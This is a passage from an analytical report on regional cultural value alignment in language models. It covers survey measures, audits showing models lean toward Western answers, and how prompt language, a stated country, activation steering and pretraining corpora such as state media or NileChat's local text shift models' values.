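Taras and colleagues also searched for the number of groups that best fitted the data, and found that four were enough for individualism and seven or eight for each of the other dimensions. This seems to favour a small number of shared targets, but the groups for individualism followed personal and national wealth instead of geography. Richer samples were more individualist than poorer ones. In their example, a lawyer in Shanghai may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Manhattan than to those of a builder a few streets away.

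Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used data from more than one questionnaire. The data included ratings by students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and WVS samples from 62 countries, with about 169,000 respondents in all. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. A regional layer would have little to change for values that people nearly everywhere rank highly.

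According to van Pinxteren, Minkov and Hofstede averaged WVS answers within 299 administrative regions of 28 countries in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012) and grouped the results with a clustering program. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 58 of 64 regions (90.6%) were grouped with other regions of their own country. This is compatible with a country share of 20% or less, though it sounds like the opposite. Averaging over many people removes most individual differences, so even a small national difference is enough to sort the regions by country.

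Grouping people by administrative region may also have made countries look more uniform than they are. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two provinces, both provinces will have the national average however much the groups disagree. Van Pinxteren therefore repeated the test with ethnolinguistic groups, using the Afrobarometer survey, which covers much more of Africa. Of 187 groups in 26 Sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67.4%) clustered with others from their own country. All the groups in Botswana, Burkina Faso and Senegal did, but Zambia's four groups fell into four different clusters.

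The two tests also used different questions. Minkov and Hofstede arrived at their 26 questions by trial and error, which may have favoured ones that separate nations well. The Afrobarometer mainly covers democracy and government, and van Pinxteren kept questions that correlated at least weakly with national value scores in 13 countries. With so few countries, a weak correlation can easily arise by chance. The 67.4% figure is rough, but it still shows that national averages hide real divisions in some African countries. Large countries elsewhere have such divisions too. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* compared 60 regions of Russia and found that they differed in individualism in much the same way as nations do.

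### Measuring distance without averages

Most of these comparisons rely on averages, and on Hofstede's individualism scale Brazil and Turkey score almost the same, 38 and 37, although Brazilians' beliefs vary more than Turks' do. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, therefore borrowed a measure of genetic distance, the fixation index, and applied it to WVS answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries:

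*F*<sub>ST</sub> = (*H*<sub>T</sub> − *H*<sub>g</sub>) / *H*<sub>T</sub>

For one question, *H*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and *H*<sub>g</sub> is the same probability for two people from one country. The index is 0 if the two countries have identical answer distributions and 1 if everyone within a country gives the same answer but that answer differs between the countries. The overall distance is the average of the index across questions.

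In another invented example, 80% of people in one country and 50% in a second think children should take in a parent. If the populations are equal in size, the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree is 0.455 across the combined population and, on average, 0.41 within a country. The index is the difference between these probabilities divided by the first, 0.045/0.455, or about 0.10. About 90% of the variation is therefore within the two countries, even though most people would call a gap of 30 percentage points large.

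Real distances are about this size. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* used the index for international students in the United States, whose home countries were between 0.025 and 0.192 from the United States. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports that Muthukrishna and colleagues found distances of up to 0.12 within countries. Some people are therefore culturally further from fellow citizens in another part of their country than Americans are from some foreign populations.

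### Country and social group in Europe

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, published in August 2026, researchers at Ghent University used the European Social Survey's 2023 and 2024 interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the survey's value questions in English to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. The main analysis covered 45 question wordings that every model answered.

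For a person's answer *a*<sub>p</sub> and a model's answer *a*<sub>m</sub> to a question with *R* options, the alignment score is

*A* = 1 − |*a*<sub>p</sub> − *a*<sub>m</sub>| / *R*

The researchers averaged this over all questions for each person, then compared countries and 15 social and demographic attributes. The last column of the table converts the score gaps into steps on a five-option question.

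| Groups compared | Gap in average score | Steps on a five-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria (highest and lowest country) | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants, compared with Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Most and least comfortable on household income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and further from those of religious people. The gaps are modest, and those between countries are larger partly because the highest and lowest of 30 countries will usually be further apart than two groups, such as men and women. But Scandinavian and central European countries scored highest, and some Balkan and Baltic countries lowest, so a single European target would hide a geographical pattern.

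Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and 15% to 22% for most models. This was at least as much as all 15 attributes combined explained. Country and attributes together explained 27.8% to 42.8%, leaving most of the variation unexplained. The team then reweighted each national sample to give every country a similar social make-up, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. However, the reweighted samples still differed noticeably in religion. Some of the apparent effect of nationality may therefore come from religious tradition, which is also one of the main differences between Inglehart and Welzel's European zones.

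These percentages measure agreement with a model and don't directly estimate how far people's values differ. A person one step above the model's answer and another one step below it get the same score. The researchers also used only one wording for each prompt. When they allowed for variation in the models' repeated answers, the absolute scores changed, but the differences between groups stayed stable.

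The most useful result for regional layers came from 21 questions about abstract values, such as wealth, loyalty to friends and following rules. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained much less of the variation on these questions than on the full set, which also covers adoption by same-sex couples, European unification and trust in the United Nations. Two people can hold similar abstract values and still disagree about adoption law, and national politics and media may well explain some of that disagreement.

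### Questions that suit a regional target

A regional target is easiest to defend for broad priorities on which neighbouring countries have similar distributions of answers. One example may be the weight people give to the individual and the group in much of Sub-Saharan Africa, where national scores are fairly close. Developers can check each question by calculating σ²<sub>country</sub> within the proposed region and comparing whole distributions as well as averages. The countries that can share a target will probably differ by topic.

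On concrete questions about sexuality, family law or political institutions, a model needs answers specific to each country, at least in Europe. Where religion, class or ethnic group divides a country, a national average is not enough either, and the model needs the spread of local answers or some indication of the user's own views. The question about the 78-year-old mother is probably one of these harder cases. Neighbouring countries may share a strong sense of duty to parents, but what a daughter can reasonably do also depends on her income and on the pensions and care homes available in her country.

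## Whose values do current models express, and how far can a prompt move them?

A country needs a layer of its own only if existing models fail to answer as its people would and a sentence in the prompt can't correct them. The first large audits suggested that models did fail. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model leaned towards American and European answers. Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models near wealthy Western countries on the cultural map, with GPT-4o very close to Finland. Both teams found that asking a model to answer for a named country could bring its answers closer to that country's, but Durmus and colleagues found that models sometimes gave stereotypes as reasons.

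Those models are now several generations old. Nearly all the models in early audits also came from American companies, so researchers couldn't tell from the results whether the lean came from the developers' country or from something common to large models everywhere.

### Do Chinese models answer like Chinese people?

To separate these explanations, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how well 36 statements about care, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity describe them. They also used 19 WVS items on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. They averaged each model's 20 answers to each item.

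They then standardised each person's and each model's ratings, so that a habit of giving high or low ratings wouldn't count, and calculated the cosine similarity between the models' ratings and the people's. This is the same as a correlation, which is 1 if a model and a person rate the items in the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

All the models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people. On the WVS items, the gap in similarity was about 0.30. The regression implies a gap of about 0.29 for Chinese models and 0.32 for American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country had no detectable effect. The team compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese, so asking in English doesn't explain the lean toward Americans. However, five models, including two Chinese ones, refused some WVS items every time, so the team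 left them out of the WVS comparison.

The moral questionnaire provides weaker evidence than the WVS items. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so almost any sensible set of answers might look somewhat American. On the WVS items, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals. Haslett and colleagues checked that every model leaned substantially further toward Americans on the moral questionnaire than the Chinese average did, but the exact size of the models' lean is hard to interpret.

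Removing the care items from the moral questionnaire reduces the lean by about a third, because models and Americans rated these statements highly and Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. On the WVS, removing any one of the items on homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex or wrongly claimed government benefits reduces the lean by 6% to 10%. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and wrongly claimed benefits.

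In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed. They took 281 statements from Kialo, an online debate site, and scored agreement with each one on Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. Agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory, for example, scores −2 on individualism. Two American and two Chinese models then argued both sides of each statement before agreeing or disagreeing. The American and Chinese models differed on all six dimensions in much the same way as the two countries' published scores.

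| | Haslett and colleagues | Negru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 Chinese, 10 American | 2 Chinese, 2 American |
| Questions | 36 statements about oneself, 19 WVS items | 281 debate statements |
| Human reference | Individual answers from 515 to 2,808 people per country and survey | One published score per country on each dimension |
| What they compared | Each model with the people of both countries | The gap between two groups of models with the gap between two countries |
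| Language | Respondents' own | Developers' own |

The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 72B. In Negru and colleagues' study, Qwen followed Chinese values on all six dimensions, but in Haslett and colleagues' study, it was closer to Americans on both surveys.

A better explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Suppose Americans rate casual sex 6 out of 10 on average and Chinese people rate it 2, while an American model answers 6.5 and a Chinese model 5.5. Both models are much closer to Americans, but they differ from each other in the same direction as the two publics. Haslett and colleagues' method detects the closeness to Americans, and Negru and colleagues' detects the difference between the models. The small effect of the developer's country on the WVS items shows that both patterns can exist in the same data.

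Negru and colleagues also made the difference look larger by using only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. When they used every statement, DeepSeek no longer fitted the Chinese pattern. It rejected hierarchy about as strongly as the American models and was the most indulgent of the four, so much of the evidence for a Chinese pattern comes from Qwen alone.

The four models being tested also labelled what each statement measured, which further weakens the scoring. Four people from the United States and Europe checked a sample and mostly accepted the labels, but no Chinese speaker checked the machine-translated statements. The agreement on all six dimensions is still unlikely to be chance. If each direction were a separate coin toss, all six would match about once in 64 attempts, but some statements count towards several dimensions, so the six results aren't independent.

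### How American is the default?

Other studies support the finding that Chinese models don't answer much like Chinese people. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave eight models Hofstede's own questionnaire 50 times each and added up the differences between each model's scores and the published scores for each of six countries. When the prompt mentioned no country, five models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest, with a total difference of 52 points over six dimensions. The two DeepSeek models differed from China by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. Negru and colleagues reached a different conclusion using the same six dimensions, so the choice of Hofstede's framework doesn't explain the disagreement.

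However, distances on this questionnaire are rough. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both American, scored closest to Iran, which is hard to believe as a description of their values. Luther and Brown also had to add a constant to each dimension to centre it at 50, and a different constant would change which country is nearest.

"American" may also be too narrow a label. A study that compares models with only Americans and Chinese will count a model with Dutch values as American if Dutch answers are closer to American than to Chinese ones. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the WVS in 11 languages. The models' answers were closest to those from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from different countries gave very similar answers, which were neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance.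 Some of the apparent closeness to particular countries may therefore come from cautious answers in the middle of the scale.

A model's developer may matter most on politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official UN languages, then identified the moral judgements in the descriptions. Models from different parts of the world judged the same people differently. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Western models sided more with traditionally Western values than Chinese models did. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at the domestic market differed from those aimed at an international one. Negru and colleagues suggest that an international audience might also explain DeepSeek's answers.

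These results are compatible with a shared default on other moral questions. Chinese regulations require models to embody socialist values, which gives developers a strong reason to control what a model writes about political leaders. They have less reason to change what it writes about casual sex or divorce. If models do share a default on such questions, a country that chose a Chinese base model over an American one might get different descriptions of politicians but much the same starting point on private life. None of these studies tested base models directly, so they can't show which stage of training produces the default.

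### The language of the question

A prompt is the cheapest way to adapt a shared model to a region. Its language and any country it names are separate signals, but people often confuse them. Mexicans and Argentines both write in Spanish, and many Indians and Nigerians write to models in English. A service that infers nationality from language will often be wrong about its users, even if the model responds sensibly to language.

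*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) varied the two signals separately. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad but ageing parents who need regular support, much like the daughter whose 78-year-old mother can't live alone. For nine countries outside the United States, the models received each dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. Two other models rated the replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

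Changing the language while keeping the stated country the same had little effect. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, which could easily be chance. Taken separately, the Claude and Gemini results are significant (*p* = 0.017 and 0.034), but neither meets the threshold of 0.0167 set by a standard correction for making three tests. Claude and Gemini also shifted in opposite directions, which is another reason not to expect local language to bring out local values.

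Advice was more collectivist when an English dilemma named a country, or when the dilemma was in the local language without naming one, than when it was in English with no country. Naming the country in English had the larger effect for every model. The size of either effect is uncertain because Jeripity Venkata compared the results only with the American baseline.

The study's main claim, that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, is doubtful. The study uses WVS item Q45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but Haslett and colleagues use Q185 for divorce, and another 2026 study of the WVS groups Q45 with items on authority. The conversion to a five-point scale also puts China's average at exactly 1 on one item and Mexico's at exactly 5. The paper states that these are the true ends of the scale, but that would require every respondent in China to have given one extreme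 answer and every respondent in Mexico the other. The same problem undermines the claim that models treat Japanese users as more group-minded than they are.

The ratings of the advice don't depend on those survey figures. One judge model rated the emphasis on personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5 for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 4.4 for Gemini, while its average rating for family orientation was 2.8. Autonomy was prominent in all the dilemmas, so the daughter would probably hear a good deal about her own choice wherever she said she came from. But these ratings came from a model, and nobody from the ten countries checked them.

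Other studies also find that language is an unreliable signal. Haslett and colleagues found a modest effect in the expected direction, with coefficients implying that switching from English to Chinese narrowed the American lead on the WVS items by roughly 0.08. In Negru and colleagues' data, however, DeepSeek rejected hierarchy more strongly in Chinese than in English, which moved it further from China's published score. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), five models took the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. Their exact positions changed between languages, but all 15 were on the economic left, and all except GPT-3.5's in French were on the libertarian side.

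Language has a clearer effect on which facts a model mentions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, in 12 languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims, and recorded whose names appeared in the almost 76,000 answers.

| Claimant | Named when asked in the associated language | Named when asked in other languages |
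|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov, radio (Russian) | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, printing (Chinese) | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont, aeroplane (Portuguese) | 81% | 66% |
| The Wright brothers, aeroplane (English) | 99% | 98% |

Asking in a claimant's associated language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.8, with the length of the answer and the claimant's prominence held constant. So a claimant the models otherwise named in half of their answers would appear in about 64%. The gain went mainly to less dominant figures, because the models named the famous English-speaking ones in every language. The models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's.

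Mentioning Popov isn't a value judgement, and most answers acknowledged that the invention was disputed. But a similar effect could influence advice indirectly. Asking in Vietnamese might bring up local care arrangements that asking in English would not, even if the model gave the mother's claim the same weight in both languages. The wording also had an effect. When the question named two rival inventors, 3.1% of answers credited one person and ignored all rivals, compared with 11.2% when it only asked who the inventor was. The daughter may therefore get a wider range of advice if she names the alternatives she wants the model to consider.

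### A stated country

There are several ways to mention a country, and they don't work equally well. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 WVS questions for 13 countries. They began with the model's answer *B* to a question in English with no country. They then changed the prompt, recorded the new answer *R*, and compared both with the distribution *H* of survey answers from that country:

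gain = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*)

Here *d* is a distance between 0 and 1, so a positive gain means the prompt moved the model closer to the country's people. The table uses Jordan as an example, but the figures are averages. All four prompts were in the survey's local language.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
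| "I am from Jordan" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Translation alone moved three of the four models slightly further from local answers. Asking for a prediction brought models closest to local answers, except with Claude, where all three ways of naming the country had about the same effect. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is less impressive because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

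The starting distances in the prediction test were between 0.31 and 0.37, so even the best prompt removed only about a fifth of the distance. This probably understates what prompts can do, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a whole distribution, and no single answer can match a divided public. In the earlier example, the public split 60, 30 and 10 between taking in a parent, shared care and professional care. If the three answers are at 0, ½ and 1 on a scale, the model's best choice is the first, and its distance from the public is still 0.3 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. GPT-5.4's average distance after the prediction prompt was 0.27, and some of that may have been disagreement among the respondents, which no prompt could remove.

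The gains were largest for countries that differ from the models' default in several obvious ways, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Religion was the easiest subject for every model. Gains were small or negative on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in institutions for India than the survey found, and it failed to predict the unusually high trust in China. The models seem to have rough but useful information about how religious a country is, and much poorer information about how its people regard their courts and government.

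Countries close to the default benefited least. For Britain, Canada and the United States, Qwen's predictions were further from the survey than its original answers. Luther and Brown found something similar when they told models to answer for France. The total distance from French scores rose by 14%, and every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. A country's name may lead a model to exaggerate whatever makes the country seem distinctive, or to fall back on a general Western profile. Either tendency would make country prompts a poor basis for a layer that has to distinguish neighbouring countries.

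Results also depend on the model. In the same study, naming the country reduced the total distance over six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 points to 792, but Llama 3.1's rose by 27%. *LLMs and Cultural Values* likewise found that explicitly prompting models with a cultural perspective helped more than prompting them in the matching language, and that doing both was no better than giving the perspective in English. The models still leaned towards the same few countries.

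The prediction results support one assumption behind a shared base, because models that answer like Westerners by default can often predict how people elsewhere would answer. But predicting an answer is a different task from advising someone. The prompt closest to ordinary use, "I am from Jordan", produced gains of between −0.007 and 0.038. It didn't ask for local advice, and some users would object if a model assumed they shared their country's majority view. A provider could instead tell the model to predict local opinion first and then take it into account. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test that, and they scored only survey answers.

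### Steering the model's internal state

Developers with access to a model's weights can also use activation steering, which needs no retraining. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, at each step through the network. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction. The developer can make this push stronger or weaker, or turn it off.

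Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used this method to move three small models along the two axes of the cultural map. They rewrote ten WVS topics as 600 choices in family, workplace and legal settings. One asks whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The team ran each of 300 situations through the model twice, once with the answer at the positive end of an axis and once with the opposite answer. Averaging the differences between the two hidden states gives the steering direction *v*:

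*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> − *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>)

The model then answers new questions with *h*′ = *h* + α*v* in place of its usual hidden state *h*, where α sets the strength of the push. The team measured the effect on the other 300 choices by comparing the probabilities of the two answers.

Steering moved the models, but not along one axis at a time. A push towards self-expression also made answers more secular, and a push towards secular values also increased self-expression. The team measured this entanglement by dividing the unintended movement by the intended one:

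*E* = |unintended movement| / |intended movement|

Moving a model one unit along the chosen axis also moved it along the other axis, by about 0.72 units for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen.

Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated across countries in the human data, with a coefficient of 0.474, so the models may have learned a real pattern. But the link seems stronger in the models. If the axes have about the same spread, a country that is one unit higher on one axis is on average only about half a unit higher on the other, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 units for a steered model.

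Some countries are hard to match because each push moves both sets of values. Suppose, as a simplified case, that one push moves a model by 1 unit in self-expression and 0.75 in secular values, and the other moves it by 0.75 in self-expression and 1 in secular values. To raise self-expression by one unit without changing secular values, a developer would need 2.3 units of the first push and 1.7 units of the second in the opposite direction. The pushes had no further effect beyond a certain strength, so corrections of this size may be impossible. A country that is more religious than the model's default but equally tolerant would therefore be hard to match.

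Combining steering with a prompt brought the models closer to the four target countries, Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, than either method did alone. It also reduced Llama's entanglement from 0.72 to 0.53 but did not eliminate it. However, accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 60.8% to as low as 53.0% for Gemma, from 73.4% to 70.0% for Qwen, and from 58.5% to 56.7% for Llama. A detailed prompt alone reduced Gemma's accuracy to 56.2%.

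These models have only 3 to 4 billion weights, and larger ones may separate the two dimensions better. The scenarios are also an imperfect measure of values. When 65 people in Vietnam answered both the original survey questions and the matching scenarios, their two sets of answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics. Steering is promising for adjusting a broad tendency, but the evidence so far doesn't support using it to set a model's values one by one to match a country's.

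### When a prompt is enough

A prompt is usually enough when the task is to describe what people in a country think, their views differ clearly from the model's default, and the subject is familiar, such as religion. A teacher who wants to compare Egyptian and British views of faith doesn't need a national model. The prompt should ask the model to predict what people in the country think, and the teacher should still check the answer against a survey, especially on politics and institutions.

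The provider of a public service can put local information in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Survey findings work better there than a country's name alone. Dang and colleagues found that profiles based on national WVS averages moved models closer to their targets than "You are a person living in" followed by the country, especially for Vietnam and India. But prompts alone produced no significant improvement in Llama, so a provider has to test the model it intends to use. A profile based on averages also describes the majority, so users who disagree with it need a way to tell the model.

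Prompts seem least adequate when a country's values are close to the model's default, when neighbouring countries differ in subtle ways, or when no one has specified a country. There is too little evidence to tell whether prompts are adequate for personal advice. Before paying for fine-tuning, a government could write a detailed prompt and ask a varied group of its citizens to judge the model's advice, including its advice to a daughter whose mother can no longer live alone. If they find that the model describes local views of family duty correctly but gives them too little weight in its advice, the government has a reason to try further training.

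## What does the pretraining corpus contribute?

A government that finds prompts inadequate has to decide which stage of training to redo. Redoing post-training is the cheap option, but it is enough only if pretraining hasn't fixed the model's values too firmly. The number of base models needed therefore depends on how much of a model's values comes from its pretraining corpus and how easily later training can change them.

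### How values get into a corpus

Some languages have far less text on the web than others, and a model's answers in a language seem to draw most heavily on text in that language. When a language has little text online, a few prolific publishers can strongly influence the model's answers in it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, found that state media supply up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

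Governments also influence the text available in widely used languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web text, for long word sequences from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in the corpus.

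Laws can also stop people from writing what they think. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered Russian-language text on some topics for this reason. As *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains, Russian law effectively criminalises public disagreement with the state on LGBT rights, so most Russian-language web pages on the subject give the state's view. A model that reproduced these pages faithfully could still misrepresent what Russians think. But filtering them means the developer, instead of the state, decides which views the model learns.

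Text in a local language may have foreign content. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) compared six Arabic corpora by checking how strongly each favoured Western names and dishes in sentences where only Arab ones made sense. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-centric, largely because many of its articles are about Western subjects. Developers often treat Wikipedia as high-quality text, and giving it extra weight could make an Arabic corpus more Western. Ordinary web pages were the third most Western-centric, possibly in part because some are translated from English. A model trained on a translated American article about care homes learns American assumptions about them along with the Arabic vocabulary.

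Outsiders may also write much of the text about a country, especially if the country publishes little in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine, and that the two take opposing positions on Crimea.

### What happens when the corpus changes

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) compared four models' answers with Egyptian and American survey responses. GPT-3.5 and the Arabic model AceGPT matched each country's responses better when prompted in that country's main language. Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on English, did better in English for both countries, and the researchers attributed this to its pretraining data. But the multilingual model mT0 matched Egyptians better in English and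 Americans better in Arabic, which is hard to explain by the share of each language in its pretraining data.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the corpus, because the models also differed in size and post-training. AceGPT's developers built it from Llama 2, so those two are the closest match, but the added Arabic training included fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Language skill could also explain the results, since a model that reads Arabic badly may misunderstand the questions and so give answers far from those of Egyptians.

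Some apparent Western bias may come from the way a language is written rather than the content of the corpus. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) tested models on the same passages in Arabic and English, with names of places, people, dishes and other items from Arab or Western culture inserted. Llama 3.3 70B correctly picked out 95.6% of Western places and 80.7% of Arab places in Arabic, compared with 99.9% and 98.6% in English. The gap almost disappeared for dishes, and the model did better on Arab names for drinks.

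A shortage of text about Arab places explains only part of this gap. Models had trouble with rare names, but also with some that appeared more than a million times in a large web corpus, many of which are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, for example, is an Arab dish but also means "flipped", while the Arabic spelling of "lasagna" has only one meaning. Words that also occur in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script, caused similar problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter models identified barely 70% of ambiguous Arab place names, compared with nearly 90% of unambiguous ones.

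Naous and Xu tested each model in both languages, so differences in size and fine-tuning between models can't explain the gap. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which store more common words as single tokens, did worse on single-token names. The main lesson is that adding more text may not fix a regional model. But recognising a place name isn't a value judgement, and the study used a public corpus as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

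Waight and colleagues came closer to isolating the corpus's effect by varying only the training text. They continued pretraining copies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages that excluded both. Each copy then received standard English-language post-training. They asked the models 144 questions about China and compared the answers with those of a model that had skipped the extra pretraining.

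After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had smaller effects in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 random web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy. All the copies had the same size and post-training, and all were trained on Chinese text, so the content of the text best explains the difference.

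The experiment measured attitudes to a government, and the results may not carry over to family duty or religion. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese, so the new text made up a larger share of its Chinese data than it would in a newer multilingual base model, though the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. The evidence from commercial models is less direct. Human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China more favourable than its English ones in 75.3% of pairs. Across 37 other countries, models tended to give more favourable answers about a government in the national language where the press was less free. This pattern is consistent with an effect of state media, but developers may also have post-trained the models differently in different languages.

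### NileChat: resuming pretraining on local text

A country can change the corpus without paying for a new base model by continuing to pretrain an existing one. In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) adapted the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 for speakers of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Little text exists in either dialect, so they used Command R+, a much larger model, to generate more.

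Command R+ first translated 5.5 million English educational texts into the two dialects. To add values, the team then turned the survey answers of Egyptian and Moroccan WVS respondents into 1,200 short descriptions of people. Command R+ wrote from the perspectives of these people, generating stories, essays, blog posts, reviews and conversations about local news or traditions, with local proverbs and expressions. The team also collected about 140,000 articles by searching the web for 11,000 local topics, such as foods, festivals and crafts.

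The local material was a small part of the final corpus because the team kept a lot of general text to prevent the model from losing what it had already learned. The table groups the team's published word counts.

| Text | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English educational text | 51.6 billion | 52.0% |
| General and news text in Modern Standard Arabic | 29.7 billion | 29.9% |
| French web text | 9.4 billion | 9.5% |
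| Educational text translated into the dialects | 4.1 billion | 4.1% |
| Other dialect text, code and mathematics | 3.7 billion | 3.7% |
| Writing based on WVS respondents | 0.6 billion | 0.6% |
| Web articles on local heritage | 0.1 billion | 0.1% |

Producing the synthetic text took about 4,400 GPU-hours, more than the 3,000 for the continued pretraining. The team then fine-tuned one copy of the model for each dialect and merged the two copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

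NileChat did much better on dialect and local knowledge than Qwen's own assistant of the same size. On a reading test, NileChat's accuracy was 73% in Egyptian and 70% in Moroccan, compared with 51% and 41% for Qwen's assistant. Another model rated cultural knowledge out of 10, and NileChat scored 5.7 for Egypt and 5.9 for Morocco, compared with 2.9 and 2.3 for Qwen's assistant.

To test the models' values, El Mekki and colleagues asked WVS questions in the local language and scored each answer by the share of respondents who had chosen it. NileChat beat Qwen's assistant on 11 of 13 groups of questions for each country. It did no better on religious values for Morocco, on political interest and participation for Egypt, or on postmaterialism for either country. This score rewards a model for always choosing the most common answer, so it doesn't test for distributional pluralism.

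The gain in values is harder to interpret than the gain in dialect. Qwen's assistant understood Moroccan Arabic poorly, so some of its survey answers may have been misunderstandings. If so, a model that understood it better would score higher without any change in values. The made-up writers and the test both came from the WVS, so NileChat may have learned the survey's answers instead of a wider outlook. NileChat's SFT also added more than 130,000 examples about local culture, so a comparison with Qwen's assistant can't show whether pretraining or SFT made the difference.

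A useful follow-up would repeat the training without the WVS-based writing and keep everything else the same. If the survey scores hardly fell, better reading or the later fine-tuning would probably explain them. Researchers would also need to test open-ended advice, where Project Tapestry's continued pretraining had little effect.

### Can local training replace a foreign base's values?

El Mekki and colleagues argue that small fine-tuning datasets may not change deep-seated cultural biases from pretraining. On this view, a base model trained mainly on foreign text has learned foreign assumptions about what is normal, and fine-tuning hides them without removing them.

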